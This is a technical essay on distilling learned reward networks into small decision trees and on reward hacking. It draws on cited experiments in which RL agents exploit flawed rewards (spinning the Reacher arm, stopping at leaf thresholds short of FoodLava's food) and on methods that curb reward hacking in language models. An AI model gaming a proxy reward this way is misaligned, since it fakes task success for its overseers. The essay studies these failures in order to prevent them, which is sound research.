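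One safeguard is to require at least two samples in every leaf. With the original spike of 1.5, the four-leaf tree then has to put x = 2.25 in the same leaf as x = 2. That leaf gives a reward of 0.75, which is less than the reward at the goal. But the rule also stops a tree from isolating a single recorded event that deserves its high reward.

Directly learned trees can contain leaves of this kind too. The 17-leaf tree that Bewley and colleagues examined for the Chase task has a leaf containing a single time step. That step came from the eighth-best recorded flight, and the leaf got the flight's high credit even though the aircraft was too far from its target to deserve it. This happened because the method spreads each flight's credit evenly over its time steps, but one wrong label from a network could produce the same kind of leaf. The leaf did no visible harm here, since the agent trained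 on the tree slightly outperformed the one trained on the gold reward.

A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, helps to show what averaging gains and what it costs. Let the gold reward $X$ and the network's error $Z$ be independent and normally distributed around zero. If an agent finds behaviour that the network scores at $\hat x$, its expected gold reward is

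$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=\hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

When the gold reward and the network's error both have variance 1, half of the agent's gain in network reward is error. Behaviour that scores two standard deviations above average on the network has an expected gold reward of 1.41.

Suppose that each leaf of a tree averages 25 states whose errors are unrelated, which cuts the error variance to 0.04. If the gold reward is constant within leaves, a leaf two standard deviations above average has an expected gold reward of 1.96. If half of the gold variance lies within leaves, the tree can't represent that half, and the figure drops to 1.36, slightly below the network's. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that neighbouring states share, which are probably common because a network tends to give similar outputs to similar states.

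### Limits on what a state can pay

A leaf's reward is an average of labels, so a tree fitted this way never gives a reward above the highest label in its training data. A formula has no such limit unless the engineer adds one, for example by passing its output through a sigmoid.

A limit on reward helps when a falsely high reward would otherwise justify a long detour. Suppose an agent receives 1 per step at the goal, and a state 20 unrewarded steps away mistakenly gives 50 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the goal is worth 100 and the detour about 4,090. If no state can give more than 1.2 per step, the detour is worth only about 98, and the agent stays.

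But limiting the network's output does not remove the false reward. If the output on the track can't exceed 1, the agent gets the same reward at the spike as at the goal. The spike is closer to the start, so an agent that discounts later rewards still stops there.

Recent experiments on limits mostly involve language models, where the reward model scores a complete answer. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained the small language model Gemma2-2B with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared several ways of turning the reward model's score $r$ into a training reward. The one they recommend is

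$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. An answer that matches the reference gets 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 5 points higher gets 0.99. The first 2 points are therefore worth 0.38 and the next 3 only 0.11.

The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning, with a correction for answer length.

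| Training reward | Limits on the reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1 |
| Score standardized by its running mean and spread | None | 0.03 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | Move during training | 0.0 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Upper limit only | 47.6 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0 |
| Sigmoid of the score minus the reference score | 0 and 1 | 70.8 |

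When the agent was trained on the raw score, the proxy reward kept rising while the answers got worse. Clipping around a running mean probably failed because the limit rises with the agent's scores, so the agent can always get more reward by scoring higher. A frozen tree avoids this problem because its maximum reward is fixed.

However, fixed limits on the reward were neither sufficient nor necessary. Fu and colleagues also tried a sigmoid that starts almost flat and then climbs abruptly. Its output stays between 0 and 1, but reward hacking still set in later in training. Of the shapes they tested, this one most resembles the step in a hard-output tree. Averaging the weights of several reward models, with no limit on the output, gave a win rate of 60.7 percent.

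The sigmoid may help partly by stabilizing training rather than by preventing exploits. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns, and very large rewards make the critic's training unstable. When Fu and colleagues switched to GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, the sigmoid helped less.

The sigmoid also keeps all answers to a prompt in the same order, so an answer that the reward model wrongly ranks first stays first, and only the extra reward for reaching it shrinks. A leaf, by contrast, gives the same reward to everything inside it, so the agent gains nothing there from pushing a feature to extremes or from making real improvements.

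### Fewer features to exploit

The Chase tree has 17 leaves and therefore 16 tests, so it could use at most 16 of the 30 available features. An agent gains nothing by manipulating a feature that its reward tree never tests. This matters because *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* found that agents often exploit features that don't affect the gold reward.

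Small trees can also leave out relevant features. In a 2020 theoretical paper cited by Gao and colleagues, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that a proxy that ignores some relevant features can, under certain conditions, lead to unlimited loss. For instance, a lander whose reward tree has no test for fuel use can waste any amount of fuel without being penalized for it.

Smaller models may also rely too heavily on the features they keep. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied language models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and found that smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as answer length. A small tree could have a similar problem if one crude feature explains most of the network's labels, because the agent could then raise its reward by manipulating that feature alone.

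Two methods for language models roughly resemble training on a simplified reward. In *AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025), a reasoning model explains 256 recorded preferences, extracts rules from its explanations and merges the duplicates. One resulting rule is that the assistant should avoid assumptions and ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. A second language model then scores each new answer 0 or 1 on every rule, and the average becomes part of the reward. This restricts the features and limits the reward, since an answer gains nothing more from a rule it already satisfies.

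Wang and Xiong tested for reward hacking by training for two passes through the data. The win rate of a model trained on the learned reward alone began to fall after step 52, while AutoRule's stayed high. A baseline with settings tuned to control answer length also kept a high win rate, but AutoRule did better on a separate benchmark.

AutoRule is a weak test of simple rewards because it adds the rules to the learned reward model instead of replacing it, so the agent can still exploit that model. The checker that applies the rules was also instructed to credit only concise answers, which counters the known exploit of writing at length. Two versions that lacked this instruction, the scaling of the rule reward, or both had win rates of 75.7 and 74.6 percent, no better than the 75.9 percent for the learned reward alone. The checker is also a network with 8 billion parameters, so the function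 that applies the rules is not simple, even though the rules are easy to read.

The second analogue, *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to replacing a reward network. It starts with a language model that was trained on human feedback and may have learned to exploit its reward. It then trains a new reward network to distinguish that model's answer from four answers by the model as it was before this training. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each answer by a small number of active features, divides the new network's score into contributions from individual features. *IR3* marks a feature as exploited if it raises the reward on known hacked answers and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

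They then train the language model further on an edited reward. One version removes the exploited features, and another penalizes them. In a test with a known gold reward, the results were:

| Training reward | Gold reward | Proxy reward minus gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| Proxy with clipped values | 3.72 | 1.48 |
| Exploited features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 |
| Exploited features penalized | 4.38 | 0.41 |

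Limiting the reward by clipping helped much less than removing features. Beigi and colleagues also trained models on unedited reconstructions of five reward models. The models trained on reconstructions won 46 to 49 percent of direct comparisons with models trained on the originals, so the two groups behaved nearly the same. This suggests that the gains in the table came from the editing.

Distilling a tree also removes features, but it drops those that reduce squared error least, whether or not agents exploit them. IR3 needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacked answers to choose its features, so it can't remove an exploit that nobody has seen.

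Penalizing exploited features worked better than removing them, and *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar. Their method edits the last layer of a reward model, which computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features. It finds the directions in which hacked answers differ from good ones and subtracts a multiple of the weight along them. A multiple of 1 makes the score ignore those directions. A higher multiple makes it penalize them, which a small tree can't do with a feature it lacks. Liu and colleagues used examples they had set aside to choose the multiples, which were between 1.1 and 2.5 for all eight reward models they edited. On the targeted kinds of hacking, the edited models preferred the good answer 21 percentage points more often on average.

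### Larger and smaller reward networks

Experiments that vary the size of the reward network test simplicity more broadly. They are relevant to averaging and the number of features, because a small network has less capacity to represent narrow peaks and unusual combinations of features. But they reveal little about limits, because a small network's output can still be unbounded.

In its appendix, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports the experiment that favours small networks. The researchers trained reward networks of different sizes on 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons, then trained agents on them. In Feeding, where a robot arm brings food to a person's mouth, agents did steadily better as the network grew, but only with the largest dataset. In Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target, increasing the network's size with that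 dataset helped at first, but agents trained on a still larger network did worse than those trained on the smallest. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks generally led to worse policies.

The researchers also measured the EPIC distance between the learned and gold rewards, both on the states used to train the reward and on the states the agent visited during its own training.

| Hidden layers of the reward network | Distance, reward-training states | Distance, agent-training states |
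|---|---|---|
| 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Three layers of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger network was closer to the gold reward on familiar states but further from it on the states the agent visited, as an advocate of small trees would expect. Bewley and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that greater capacity raises the risk of learning the wrong features, but the paper's own conclusion is only that greater capacity does not necessarily lead to better policies.

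Gao and colleagues found the opposite pattern in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold reward and labelled pairs of answers. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these comparisons, and a policy with 1.2 billion parameters trained on each proxy. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve was close to

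$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The same $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 (made-up values), the peak moves from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and the gold reward there rises from 1.36 to 1.79. A larger proxy therefore let the policy train for longer and reach a higher gold reward before it declined. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to failures outside the reward model's training data, so in their setting larger reward models were more robust outside that data.

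Both results can hold because extra capacity is not equally useful in the two experiments. The 52,326 robot comparisons are all the possible pairs of only 324 recorded episodes, and a large network can fit the peculiarities of so few episodes. Gao and colleagues used answers to a wide range of prompts, and their reward models started from GPT-3 models that had already learned a lot about language. The larger ones had probably learned more useful features before they were trained on any comparisons.

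The gold rewards also differ in complexity. In Reacher, the gold reward is a penalty for distance from the target plus a penalty for effort, which a small network can represent. In the language experiment, the gold reward is a large network, which a small proxy can only approximate crudely.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss (error on comparisons held out of training) are equally robust whatever their size. This fits part of the robot experiment, where larger networks trained on little data tended to have worse validation accuracy and produce worse policies. But the paper reporting that experiment also describes networks with over 99 percent test accuracy that still produced poor policies.

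Later work on language models has not established a simple rule about size. Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on choosing between good and hacked answers. The models chose the good answer between 67.5 and 84.1 percent of the time. The largest scored 79.9 percent, below one with 3 billion parameters (82.8) and one with 8 billion (84.1), but well above the 1.8-billion model from its own family (70.0). Size seems to help when other things are equal, but differences in training can outweigh it.

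More elaborate reward models can also lose their advantage once an agent trains on them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that write out their reasoning before judging an answer predict preferences better than models that judge directly, but the gains shrink and often reverse during policy training.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined the amount of data instead. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each test prompt, they generated up to 8,192 answers and picked the one that the proxy scored highest. At all three sizes, the best gold reward they could reach this way rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Increasing $M$ from 600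 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 percent.

They also prove an upper limit in a simplified model. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. However an agent uses the comparisons, its expected gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

The same limit would apply to a tree distilled from a network trained on those comparisons. Such a tree might lose less of the information in them, but it can't add any. The model assumes that the gold rewards of different answers are unrelated, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. The exact limit does not apply to control tasks, where similar states usually deserve similar rewards.

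All of these networks are far larger than a readable tree. The smallest proxy that Gao and colleagues report has 3 million parameters, and they excluded two smaller ones whose accuracy was close to chance. A tree with 20 leaves contains 58 numbers: 19 features to test, 19 thresholds and 20 rewards.

With distillation, however, an engineer can use a large network to learn from scarce human judgments and a small tree to smooth out some of the network's narrow errors. This combination is most promising when a few tests can express the gold reward, as in the digit gridworlds. When the gold reward is as complicated as a judgment about the quality of an answer, a small tree will probably leave out too much of it.

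## Flaws that pass into the surrogate

A small tree tends to leave out a network's mistake if the mistake affects few labelled states or barely changes their labels. But many flaws in learned rewards are more widespread. If an irrelevant feature accompanies good behaviour throughout the data, the network may reward it in a large share of states, and a tree fitted to the network's outputs will probably copy the mistake in one of its first splits.

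### Why a broad flaw survives

CART picks the split that most reduces squared error. If a split divides $n$ states into groups of $n_L$ and $n_R$ with mean labels $\bar y_L$ and $\bar y_R$, the reduction is

$$\frac{n_L n_R}{n}\,(\bar y_L - \bar y_R)^2.$$

Suppose a network overestimates the reward by 1.5 in 10 of 1,000 states, and all labels are otherwise equal. Separating those ten states reduces the tree's total squared error by 9.9 × 2.25, or about 22. If the network instead overestimates the reward by 0.5 in 500 of the states, separating them reduces the error by 250 × 0.25, or 62.5. The second mistake is a third as large per state, but copying it reduces the tree's error by almost three times as much.

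Averaging within a leaf flattens a narrow peak in the network's reward, but it doesn't remove an error that covers the whole leaf. If the network's reward is 0.5 too high for every state in a leaf, the leaf's reward is too. Pruning doesn't help much either, because it removes the least useful splits first, and splits that reproduce a broad error help the tree match the network. A formula search also tends to keep broad errors, since a term that explains half the data usually improves the fit enough to justify its extra length.

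Flaws that pass into the surrogate often start in the comparisons used to train the reward model. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward model can fit all the answers using colour alone, and may then favour a small red box over a large blue one. A tree distilled from that model would split on colour, because colour determines the model's labels.

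### A flaw the network never had

Distillation can also create such a flaw. Suppose the network does judge boxes by size, but the engineer labels only recorded states, in which every large box is red. Splitting on colour then reduces the error as much as splitting on size, so the algorithm could pick either. If it picks colour, the tree could match the network on every label and still reward boxes for their colour instead of their size.

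Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, measured this effect in image classifiers. They distilled large networks into smaller ones that had to distinguish five kinds of wading birds. In the most extreme condition, every training image had a handwritten digit in one corner that matched the kind of bird, while the digits in the test images were random. The three large networks still classified 97 to 100 percent of the test images correctly. The small networks that had learned only from the large networks' outputs scored 45.6, 32.0 and 24.0 percent, where guessing gives 20. The same small networks had scored 90 percent or more when trained and tested on images without digits.

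These students were neural networks, so the figures don't carry over to trees. Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, write that distillation makes reliance on such cues worse when the student has less capacity than the teacher, and a 20-leaf tree certainly has less. The most robust method that Chormai and colleagues tested kept accuracy between 58 and 86 percent, but it also matches the student's internal layers to the teacher's, and a tree has no such layers.

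An engineer with a reward network can label new states in which the features vary independently, such as a large blue box and a small red one. The tree will then learn size if the network's reward depends on size, but if the reward depends on colour, the tree will copy that flaw more reliably than before. Better coverage therefore removes only the flaws that distillation would have added.

### CartPole: a limit that neither model learned

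In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart along a track. Kalra and Brown used a gold reward of 1 for each step in which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. A program with access to this reward made 2,000 comparisons of 20-step clips. The clips came from an agent acting at random, and its pole usually fell long before the cart reached the 2.4-unit limit.

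Episodes continued after the pole fell, so the cart could still leave the permitted range. By then the reward was 0, so the cart's position did not affect it. In almost every state with an upright pole, the cart was within its limits. Once a model has separated upright poles from fallen ones, using the cart's position would therefore barely improve its fit to the data.

Kalra and Brown trained a four-leaf soft tree and a small network on these comparisons, using only the cart's position and the pole's angle as inputs. They then trained ten agents on each reward from the usual starting positions near the centre, and ten more from positions between 2.35 and 2.45, right at the limit. The table shows gold returns, which have a maximum of 200.

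| Reward | Centre, mean | Centre, interquartile mean | Edge, mean | Edge, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 200.0 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 200.0 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Network | 156.3 | 179.5 | 20.7 | 8.8 |
| Gold reward | 200.0 | 200.0 | 172.0 | 185.3 |

When the cart started at the centre, agents trained on the tree with hard output did as well as those trained on the gold reward. When it started at the edge, agents trained on either learned reward kept the pole up but did not keep the cart within its limits, because the learned rewards gave them no incentive to move back towards the centre. Lack of practice can't explain the failure, since agents trained on the gold reward had the same practice from the edge and learned to stay in range.

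Three of the ten agents trained on the network that started at the centre seem to have lost skills they had already learned. This pulled the group's mean down to 156.3, so that mean is weak evidence that the tree was a better reward. Among those that started at the edge, a few unusually good results raised the mean to 20.7, but the interquartile mean was 8.8, about the same as the tree's.

The experiment shows two very different models learning the same flaw from the same comparisons. It doesn't show distillation copying a flaw, because the tree wasn't distilled from the network. If an engineer did distill this network, using it to label upright states beyond the limit would probably not help, because it would give most of them a high reward too.

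Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment because nothing looks wrong as long as the agent starts near the centre. They use the same term for the flaw in their Breakout tree.

### RoboCar: driving away from the goal

In CartPole the reward lacked a test that it needed. Bewley and Lecue found the opposite problem in RoboCar, a simulated task in which a car has to drive around four obstacles to a goal. They recorded an agent while it trained on the gold reward, then asked 62 people to compare pairs of recordings, which yielded 620 answers. The tree learned from those answers works roughly like this, with $y$ for the car's vertical position on the map:

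```
if distance to goal < 1.16:              highest reward
else if distance to goal < 5.84:         small positive reward
else if y is outside -1.64 to 1.68:      negative reward
else if the goal is behind the car:      positive reward
else:                                    negative reward
```

"Behind" here means more than about 123 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead (the thresholds are bearings of −2.15 and 2.18 radians).

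The first two tests make sense, but the test on $y$ comes from the way episodes start. The goal appears in a random place, but the car always starts at $y = 0$ facing right, so goals on the right are easier to reach. In most successful recordings, the car therefore drove straight ahead and rarely left a narrow band around $y = 0$. The tree penalized leaving that band, although some goals lie outside it.

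The bearing tests have a different cause. Many successful cars first turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove straight at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle for a long time. Because each episode's return was spread evenly over its steps, time spent facing away looked valuable. Suppose a successful 200-step episode has a return of 10 and an unsuccessful one a return of 0. Far from the goal, the successful car spends 40 steps facing away and 20 facing the goal, while the unsuccessful one spends 150 steps stuck facing it. Facing away then averages 0.05 per step, and facing the goal averages (20 × 0.05)/170, or about 0.006.

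Bewley and Lecue couldn't explain one further bearing split, at −0.676 radians, and put it down to chance imbalances in the data.

Agents trained on this tree sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no attempt to. In one training run, visits to the goal peaked at around episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined. One episode near the end was a case of reward hacking, since it ranked in the top tenth by the tree's reward even though the car drove straight ahead with the goal behind it.

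When a program answered comparisons of the same recordings using the gold reward, agents trained on the resulting tree did as well as the agent that had produced the recordings, so the recordings alone didn't cause the failure. Bewley and Lecue suspect that the people penalized contact with obstacles inconsistently. Later comparisons also depended on the program's earlier answers, whereas the survey used only randomly chosen pairs.

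A smaller tree might have been better. Distance to the goal predicted the answers best, so the tree used it for its first two splits. A tree with only those splits would have rewarded only closeness to the goal, but it would have given the agent no guidance until it came within 5.84 units. A distilled tree would not need to spread returns evenly over steps, but the network it was distilled from would have learned from the same answers and could have made the same mistake.

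### Distractor features in Reacher

*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examines reward networks that receive irrelevant inputs. (The final version is titled *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.) In Reacher, the gold reward depends on distance from the target and effort, but only five of the network's 13 inputs describe these. The other eight are distractors: the target's coordinates, the sines and cosines of the joint angles, and the joints' angular velocities.

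The table shows results for the largest dataset, averaged over three runs. All the comparisons in that dataset agree with the gold reward. The "network's agent" was trained on the learned reward, and the "gold agent" on the gold reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Return on network, network's agent | Return on network, gold agent | Gold return, network's agent | Gold return, gold agent |
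|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | −47.2 | 248.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 94.3% | −1.4 | −6.3 | −747.1 | 178.6 |

In all four tasks, the network gave the agent trained on it a higher return than the gold agent, so the agents had learned to do what the network rewarded. In Reacher, these agents succeeded in 10 percent of episodes, compared with 82.7 percent for the gold agents. More data did not fix the problem. Between the smallest and largest datasets, test accuracy in Reacher rose from 93.9 to 96.6 percent, but the gold return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

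The Reacher network had learned to give slightly more reward for higher angular velocity. Agents exploited this by spinning the arm very fast, which brought far more learned reward than reaching for the target.

Removing the distractors generally improved the agents' performance, but not in Feeding, where the main flaw involved a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The network gave more reward the further the spoon moved in one direction, even past the mouth and behind the person's head. An earlier experiment by Tien and colleagues shows how much the choice of features matters. A linear reward that used only a few hand-picked features from the gold reward led to success rates of 99.7 percent in Feeding and 90.7 percent in itch scratching. Adding the raw observations made agents do worse, although it gave the reward model strictly more information.

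Whether a small tree would have copied the spinning flaw depends on which states the engineer labels. Suppose the network adds 0.01 to the reward for each unit of angular velocity. If recorded velocities lie between −5 and 5, they change the labels by at most 0.05, and a small tree would probably not split on velocity. Now suppose the engineer adds states from an agent that spins at 200 units, perhaps to make the tree more faithful to the network. The velocity term raises those labels by 2, so velocity may well become the first split. In this case, the flaw has a large effect on the labels only after an agent has exploited it.

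Correcting the network first would be better, but new comparisons don't always do that. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled behaviour from the latest agent, added comparisons and continued training for 50 rounds, but the problem remained. Hwang and colleagues ask people for a short reason with each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box", and train the reward so that the stated reason accounts for the choice. This raised the learned reward's accuracy by up to 1.5 times over other methods under shifts in the data, including swapped colours.

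### Reading the tree before training

An advantage of tree rewards is that a person can find such a flaw before any agent trains on it, but the flaws in the cases above would not have been equally easy to find.

One test in the RoboCar tree plainly rewards facing away from the goal, and anyone who knew the task could have questioned it without watching an agent. But Bewley and Lecue diagnosed the flaw only after the agents had failed. Before then, a reader might have accepted the test, because the car sometimes has to turn away from the goal to get around an obstacle. To understand the test on $y$, a reader would also have to know where the car starts and which goals the recorded agent usually reached.

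The flaw in the CartPole tree is harder to spot because nothing in the tree looks suspicious. The tree lacks a boundary at ±2.4, and only someone who already knows about that limit would look for it. Kalra and Brown knew about the limit because they had written the gold reward, and they chose the edge starts to expose the flaw. Someone who had asked only for a balanced pole would probably have approved the tree.

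The network has only two inputs, so a plot of its output for every position and angle would have shown the same gap before any agents were trained. The researchers therefore overstate the difference in this task when they argue that they had to train agents to find the flaw in the network.

A tree has a clearer advantage when there are many inputs. If a tree for Reacher tested angular velocity, a reader who knew that only distance and effort mattered would see the problem at once. Tien and colleagues found the flaw in their network by measuring how its output responded to each input, but they did so using the behaviour of agents already trained on that network. The response to velocity was slight, and it looked important only once they also saw how fast the arm was spinning. In Feeding, even a tree could mislead a reader, because a test on the spoon's position looks reasonable. The reader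 would have to ask whether the leaf still gives a reward when the spoon is behind the person's head.

A reader who finds a flaw in the tree also can't tell from the tree alone how much harm it will do. That requires some idea of what an agent can do in the environment. The CartPole tree is wrong about position, yet agents that start at the centre get a perfect score with it. In Beam Rider, agents trained on a flawed tree learned to avoid shooting.

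All of this assumes that the tree uses hard output and is small enough to read. Kalra and Brown could interpret their four-leaf tree for digits, but had trouble working out how the 16-leaf version made its decisions.

A tree of yes-or-no tests is easy to edit once a reader has found a flaw. An engineer could add the missing limit to a CartPole tree by hand, or delete the tests on $y$ and bearing from the RoboCar tree. Kalra and Brown leave repairing flawed trees to future work, and Bewley and Lecue recommend more balanced recordings or comparisons collected while the agent trains.

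## Exploits at the thresholds of a tree

A tree can test all the right features and still reward the wrong behaviour if its thresholds are slightly off. Fitting places each threshold somewhere between two recorded states, and an agent penalised for effort has a reason to stop exactly at the threshold. This does no harm if the threshold lies just inside the region that deserves the reward, but if it lies just outside, the agent can miss out on the true reward entirely.

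### Why an agent stops at the edge of a leaf

Once an agent is inside a leaf, it gets no more reward for going further in, so where it stops depends on other factors, such as fuel or time. If going further carries any penalty, the agent does best at the point in the leaf with the smallest penalty, which is usually on the edge it reaches first.

Averaging makes this worse, because a state that the reward network labels 0 can get a high reward if the other states in its leaf have high labels. Suppose a leaf contains nine states that the network labels 1 and a tenth, easier to reach, that it labels 0. The tree gives all ten a reward of 0.9, so an agent that stops at the tenth collects 0.9 per step instead of 0.

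The position of a threshold is partly a guess. Suppose it lies halfway between the last unrewarded sample and the first rewarded one. If the true boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in that gap, the leaf starts too early half of the time and includes a strip that should get no reward. Denser sampling makes this strip narrower but doesn't make it less likely to occur.

Bewley and Lecue use recorded values as thresholds in tests of the form "feature ≥ c", which is safe for a leaf's lower edge but risky for its upper edge. A leaf above the threshold starts at a recorded state that belongs in it. A leaf below the threshold extends up to the first recorded state that doesn't belong in it, so it includes the whole gap between the recorded states on either side. A leaf that rewards low height is bounded by the risky upper edge.

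When a leaf has thresholds on several features, the point that is easiest for the agent to reach is often a corner. In a leaf bounded on three features, the region within a tenth of the leaf's width from the easiest edge on each feature makes up 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or a thousandth, of the leaf's volume. Evenly spread test samples would hardly ever fall there, but a well-trained agent may go there in every episode.

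### The track with a travel cost

On the one-dimensional track, the gold reward is 1 from x = 8 to x = 10, and the two-leaf tree gives 1 from x = 7.5 upwards. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 for each unit it travels and collects reward for 20 steps wherever it stops.

| Stopping point | Return on the tree | Gold return |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 19.25 | −0.75 |
| 8 | 19.20 | 19.20 |
| 9 | 19.10 | 19.10 |

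The agent stops at 7.5, which reduces its travel penalty by 0.05 but earns no gold reward. Without the travel penalty, all three stopping points would have the same return under the tree, and chance during training would determine where the agent stopped.

Adding a sample at x = 7.6, which the network labels 0, moves the threshold to 7.8. The agent then stops at 7.8, saves 0.02 and still earns no gold reward. If the engineer labels that point too, the threshold moves to 7.9, and another round moves it to 7.95. Each round halves the stretch in which the tree is wrong, so the tree's fidelity approaches perfect, but the agent's gold reward stays at zero.

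Moving the threshold to 8, the lowest sample that the network rewards, fixes the problem. An engineer could do the same to any tree after fitting it, by shrinking each high-reward leaf until its edges lie on states that the network scored highly. The tree would then miss some states that deserve a reward, but that mistake does much less harm here, because an agent that has to go slightly further than necessary loses a few hundredths of a point.

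Real agents rarely stop at an exact point. Suppose the agent's position varies evenly by up to 0.5 on either side of the point it aims for. If it aimed for 7.5, it would be outside the leaf half the time, so it aims for 8 and stays between 7.5 and 8.5. Half of its steps then earn gold reward. If the threshold is 7.8 instead, the agent aims for 8.3, and 80 percent of its steps earn gold reward.

Every improvement in the threshold helps this imprecise agent, but a precise agent gains nothing until the threshold reaches 8. An agent that becomes more precise with training can therefore lose gold return on a tree that worked well for it earlier.

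### Soft trees

With soft output, the reward keeps rising beyond the threshold, so the agent has a reason to go on. For a single test at 7.5 in a soft tree like those of Kalra and Brown, the reward is $\sigma(\beta(x-7.5))$, where $\beta$ again sets the steepness. The agent stops where a little more travel costs as much as it adds over the 20 steps:

$$20\,\beta\,\sigma(1-\sigma) = 0.1.$$

The table solves this for three values of $\beta$ and also shows how well each tree fits the eleven whole-number samples.

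| Tree | Total squared error on the samples | Stopping point | Steps with gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, β = 2 | 0.149 | 10.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Soft, β = 5 | 0.012 | 8.9 | 20 of 20 |
| Soft, β = 20 | below 0.00001 | 7.9 | 0 of 20 |
| Hard | 0 | 7.5 | 0 of 20 |

With $\beta = 5$ the exploit disappears. With $\beta = 20$ the reward is already 0.9997 at x = 7.9, so the agent has almost nothing to gain by going further. With $\beta = 2$ the reward is still rising at x = 10, and the agent passes through the region where it should have stopped.

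Soft output therefore helps only within a range of steepness, which depends on how much reward the agent loses by travelling and how long it stays. The fitting algorithm uses neither. It tends to produce steep trees because they match the samples better, and it can make a tree steeper by enlarging the weights even if the engineer holds $\beta$ fixed. Some of the soft trees in the digit gridworlds became too steep for soft output to help.

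### FoodLava: stopping short of the food

The clearest real examples come from FoodLava, a navigation task that Bewley and Lecue built. The agent steers a dot around two walls in a maze of 10 by 10 units. The gold reward is 1 for each step in the food region, where both coordinates are at least 8, −1 for each step in the lava, where the horizontal position is at most 3, and 0 everywhere else. Episodes last 200 steps, so an agent that settles just outside the food region gets no gold reward for the rest of the episode.

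In the first run with live human feedback, one person made 600 comparisons during the first 100 episodes of training. Bewley and Lecue then froze the tree and trained the agent for 300 more episodes. The agent quickly reached a high return on the tree, but after the freeze its gold return gradually fell. The leaf with the highest reward covered the food and a margin around it, and the agent sometimes stopped in the margin.

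This is a threshold exploit rather than just poor learning, because the agent's gold return fell as it kept optimizing the frozen tree.

The word "sometimes" also fits the mechanism. None of the trees that Bewley and Lecue learned from human comparisons had a test on the agent's actions, so the reward did not penalize movement itself. An agent in the margin got the same reward whether it stopped there or went on to the food.

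Bewley and Lecue trained agents on FoodLava trees in five settings. In two, the tree learned from recordings of an earlier agent and stayed fixed while the new agent trained. In the other three, it learned from the new agent's own episodes. The program in the table uses the gold reward to answer comparisons.

| Who compared | Episodes compared | Tree frozen | Well-paid leaf | What agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
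| Program | Recordings | Before training | Too tall | Sometimes stopped just below the food |
| 62 people | Recordings | Before training | Covered the whole upper third of the maze | Solved most of the maze but had no incentive to go on to the food |
| Program | The agent's own | After episode 100 | Almost exactly the food region | Reached the food, with occasional failures |
| One person, first run | The agent's own | After episode 100 | Extended past the food | Sometimes stopped short |
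| One person, second run | The agent's own | After episode 300 | Smaller, within the food region | Reliably entered the food |

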